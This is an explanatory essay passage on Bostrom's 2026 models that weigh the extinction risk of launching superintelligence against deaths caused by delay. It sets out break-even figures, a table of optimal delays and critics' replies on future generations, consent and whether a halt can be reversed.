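Bostrom's 2026 models include the deaths during a delay but leave out future generations. He uses them to find what would give people now alive the longest or best lives. He presents this goal as a possible part of a moral view, not as the right one.

The simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without superintelligence, Bostrom gives the average person 40 more years, because life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at about 0.07%, the rate for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. At that rate, people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

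(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97%. In the terms of the break-even rule, a permanent halt is worth 40/1,400, or about 3%, of a successful launch.

The threshold depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average person's remaining 40, the threshold would be 33%. It also depends on how much people value distant years. If they discount each later year by 3%, Bostrom's formulas give a threshold of about 44%, because most of the 1,400 years then count for very little. Bostrom warned a critic that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" would be highly misleading. The model shows only that a launch would increase average life expectancy.

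A second model allows for waiting while safety research lowers the risk. The best delay depends on how high the risk is at first and how quickly it falls:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk starts at 20% | 50% | 80% | 50%, with 3% discounting | 80%, with 3% discounting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | never | never |
| 0.1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 142 years | 612 years |
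| 1% | launch now | launch now | 14 years | 29 years | 76 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 11 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The yearly falls are proportional, so a 10% fall takes a risk of 50% to 45% in the first year.

In Bostrom's undiscounted results, long delays are best only when the risk is very high and safety research makes slow but real progress. If research is fast, the risk soon becomes low and there is little reason to keep waiting. If it is extremely slow, people die before the research has helped them much. The longest finite delay is 58 years, for a risk that starts at 99% and falls by 0.1% a year. If the risk starts at 99% and research makes no progress, it is best never to launch.

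With discounting, some of the delays are much longer than a human life. These models count only people alive today, all of whom would be dead in 612 years, so for them a delay that long is a permanent halt. Even a calculation that usually favors haste can therefore favor giving up superintelligence if the danger is great and safety research is making no progress.

The calculated delays also leave a lot of risk. In a more cautious version, Bostrom discounts the future and gives each extra year of life less weight than the one before, though he also assumes that life after a launch would be twice as good. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch is after about eight years, when the chance of killing everyone is still 21%. If the risk halves every year, it is about 4% at the best launch time.

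When Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once a fully capable system exists, the best plan is often to build the system quickly and then pause before releasing it. In one case, the system would normally be ten years away and the risk starts at 50%. People alive today would do best to have the system immediately, if that were possible, and then wait 1.3 years before releasing it. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth." This result and his model of safety testing both depend on the assumption that a system can do no harm before its release.

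Better medicine would make waiting more attractive. Bostrom calculates that if people became confident that aging would slow by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years would expose them to less risk of death than waiting ten years does now. One reader objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is without superintelligence, although it could change his results considerably. Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine has been slow so far, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up.

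Someone who accepts these models should worry about any pause that outlasts the people now alive, even if it eventually ends. That makes the relevant *s* much larger. If bans end at the rough historical rate of 2.7% a year, about a third last at least 40 years, and one in fifteen lasts at least a century.

### If future generations count

Bostrom reached almost the opposite conclusion in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), where he considered everyone who might ever live. He calculated that the galaxies around ours have room for so many people that every second of delay in settling them loses more than ten trillion potential lives. He still concluded that safety matters far more than speed, because reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

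Galaxies last for billions of years. If the future would last a billion years and every year is equally valuable, a delay of ten million years loses 1% of its value. Reducing extinction risk by one percentage point saves about the same amount in expectation. A delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of that.

This defense of delay fails if the delay never ends, because a permanent halt loses nearly all of that future. Under the break-even rule, a pause that cuts the risk from 20% to 19% isn't worthwhile if it has more than a 1.2% chance of becoming permanent. On this view, a guaranteed delay of ten million years is about as bad as a 1% chance of never going ahead. People who hold this view can accept a very long pause, but they should accept only a small chance that it becomes permanent.

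They also have little reason to value a permanent halt highly, unless people could settle other stars without superintelligence. A civilization confined to one planet would have about a ten-trillionth of the population Bostrom imagined, and at a 0.1% yearly risk of destruction, it would survive for only about a thousand years on average. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that humanity may be in a "time of perils," when it can build weapons that could destroy it but isn't yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. If so, stagnation would keep people in the dangerous period, and faster growth could improve their long-run chances of survival even if it raised the risk for a while. People who don't think a larger population makes the future proportionally better may still highly value a small civilization that lasts.

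Even if only humanity's survival matters, waiting eventually stops being worthwhile. In a 2021 model that Bostrom cites, Binder weighs the one-time risk from superintelligence against the risks that accumulate during a delay. Waiting makes sense as long as each year of safety work removes more risk than the year adds. Suppose the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by a tenth every year, while other causes carry a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction. Humanity should then wait about 29 years, until the AI risk is just under 1%. With the same starting risk and rate of progress, Bostrom's undiscounted model for people alive today gives a much shorter wait of eight months.

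In 2003 Bostrom already observed that people who care only about those who will exist anyway would have to balance safety against speed, since some people alive today might benefit from the new technology if it came soon enough. The 2026 paper works out that half of the argument and leaves the other half for later, so the difference between the two papers isn't simply a change of mind.

### Would humanity be doomed without AI?

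The break-even rule favors pausing much less if a world without advanced AI is also likely to end badly. In *Pause For Thought*, Alexander compared his 20% estimate of the risk from AI with a more than 50% chance that, without AI, people would be "dead or careening towards Venezuela" within a century. He was still open to short pauses, because most of the problems he feared would take generations to become critical.

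If Alexander's 50% chance of ruin from other dangers over a century is spread evenly across the years, it comes to about 7% over ten years. Under the rule, a ten-year pause would then have to cut the AI risk from 20% to below about 14% to be worthwhile, even if it had no chance of becoming permanent. A two-year pause would only have to cut it to below 19%. If the other dangers build up slowly, as Alexander expects, smaller reductions would be enough to justify either pause.

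But his 20% is the chance that AI destroys the world, while his 50% includes decline that people would survive. Venezuela's economy shrank by around three-quarters between 2013 and 2020, and millions of people left, but a country can recover from that. Treating such a decline as equal to extinction makes a pause look much worse than it is.

Heninger doubts the 50% figure. He agrees that engineered diseases, economic stagnation, threats to democracy and falling confidence in the future are real problems, but he doesn't think they create anywhere near that much risk of death or dystopia in a hundred years, and he wouldn't accept a 20% risk of extinction from AI to avoid them. He cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about a 1 in 30 chance that engineered pandemics cause an existential catastrophe over the next century. Ord's figure for AI was 1 in 10. Heninger also notes that it isn't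 clear whether more powerful AI would make defense against pandemics easier or harder. On politics, he thinks forecasters should consider both the last decade, which has been bad in most countries, and the last century, which has been wonderful.

Neither man derived his estimate from a model. Their disagreement affects how much a permanent halt to AI would be worth, as well as how dangerous it is to wait. Heninger expects life without advanced AI to keep improving, so he would still value a permanent halt highly, while Alexander expects decline and would value it little. If both put the risk from AI at 20% now and 10% after a pause, Heninger might accept a one in four chance that the pause never ends, while Alexander might accept no more than one in ten.

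### Replies to Bostrom

The mathematician Olle Häggström, who counts Bostrom among his main influences, responded to the 2026 paper in *Full speed ahead!* (2026). His main objection is that it leaves out future generations, whom Bostrom had spent much of his career defending. Bostrom says that he is considering only one perspective and isn't recommending a policy, which Häggström calls a "deniability clause." Häggström thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this half of the analysis first, when the other half might come too late to matter. He also worries that policymakers will take the results literally.

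Häggström also thinks the models misrepresent what people now alive want. He doubts that ordinary people would say they'd accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000, though he doesn't cite a survey. The evidence on how much people care about humanity's future is mixed. Stefan Schubert and colleagues found in 2019 that most people didn't consider extinction uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way, but many more did when asked to think about the long-term consequences.

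Häggström also finds it elitist that Bostrom never mentions consent. He argues that nobody should launch superintelligence without the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. He doesn't ask for unanimity, because that would amount to a complete ban. But a majority might also refuse for a very long time, and the pause would last as long as they did. Häggström would presumably accept this, since people would have chosen it, but Bostrom's old and sick patients would die because younger and healthier people had chosen to wait.

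Another critic, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit, replied on LessWrong, the forum where Bostrom posted the paper. He pointed out that people want things that a count of life-years misses, such as happy lives for their children or the world's survival. Bostrom had argued that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because the young also want their parents and grandparents to live. That may be true of living relatives, but it leaves out the grandchildren people hope to have.

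Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said that Bostrom's choice of moral view had settled the answer before any calculations began. He argued that earlier generations using the same reasoning would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality and probably gone extinct long ago. This overstates the problem a little. With 40 years to lose and 1,400 to gain, a gamble has to succeed at least 3% of the time, which rules out most supposed routes to immortality. But the objection still has force, because a medieval king who reasoned this way would have had to accept a 95% chance of killing all his subjects for a 5% chance of making them immortal. Bostrom answered that governments do give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now. Habryka replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity ends.

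Another reader pointed out that Bostrom's model rates a 97% chance that everyone dies as exactly as good as a plan that is certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would be horrified by the plan, but it would leave survivors who could rebuild, so anyone who cares at all about the future should think the gamble is worse. Bostrom replied that deliberately killing people may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected deaths are equal, and that some people also care how unequal the results are. Those are reasons to find the plan especially wrong, but they don't make the gamble acceptable.

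The reader who made this comparison also tested how much the results change if people care slightly about future generations, enough to give up a tenth of their own life expectancy to make humanity safer. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth every year, people thinking only of themselves do best to wait eight months, and they can expect to live another 1,120 years. People willing to give up a tenth of that would wait 11 years and could expect to live another 1,008. By Bostrom's formula, the longer delay lowers the risk at launch from about 19% to 6%. People willing to give up half of their life expectancy would wait at least 28 years in every case the reader tested. The advice to hurry therefore depends on ignoring future people almost completely.

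### Can a halt always be reversed?

A simple argument for pausing is that a society that stops by mistake can start again later, but if going ahead causes extinction, nobody will be left to learn from the mistake.

In the break-even rule, this amounts to setting *s* to zero, so any pause that lowers the risk is worth having. But people who fear a permanent halt worry that nobody will reverse it, so assuming a reversal can't reassure them.

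A weaker version of the argument is more convincing. Extinction is permanent, while a halt is permanent only if everyone who could end it keeps failing to. A one-year pause is therefore a much smaller commitment than a launch, because people can reconsider when it ends. This is a good reason to prefer a short pause when the evidence is unclear. It becomes less convincing as the pause gets longer, since engineers lose their skills and the authority enforcing the ban may become harder to challenge.

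Alexander described a way for a halt to become irreversible without a world government. Restrictions might slow progress in chips and methods enough to keep AI too expensive to build in secret until civilization loses the ability to advance technology at all. He thought this would be surprising, but more likely than a global police state. The ban would then have to last only until civilization had declined enough to make it unnecessary.

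One of Bostrom's commenters was more hopeful and suggested that humanity would probably rebuild after a catastrophe and that totalitarian governments without superintelligence would eventually collapse. If that is right, *s* is tiny and people who care about the distant future have no reason to hurry. But the commenter wasn't confident of it, and a collapse after several centuries wouldn't help anyone alive today.

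Even a pause that ends on schedule does some irreversible harm if Bostrom is right about medicine. At the current rate, about 620 million people would die during a ten-year pause. Some of them would have died anyway before new treatments reached them, and a launch that went wrong would have killed everyone. But for those whom a successful launch would have saved, a pause that ends after their death is as bad as one that never ends.
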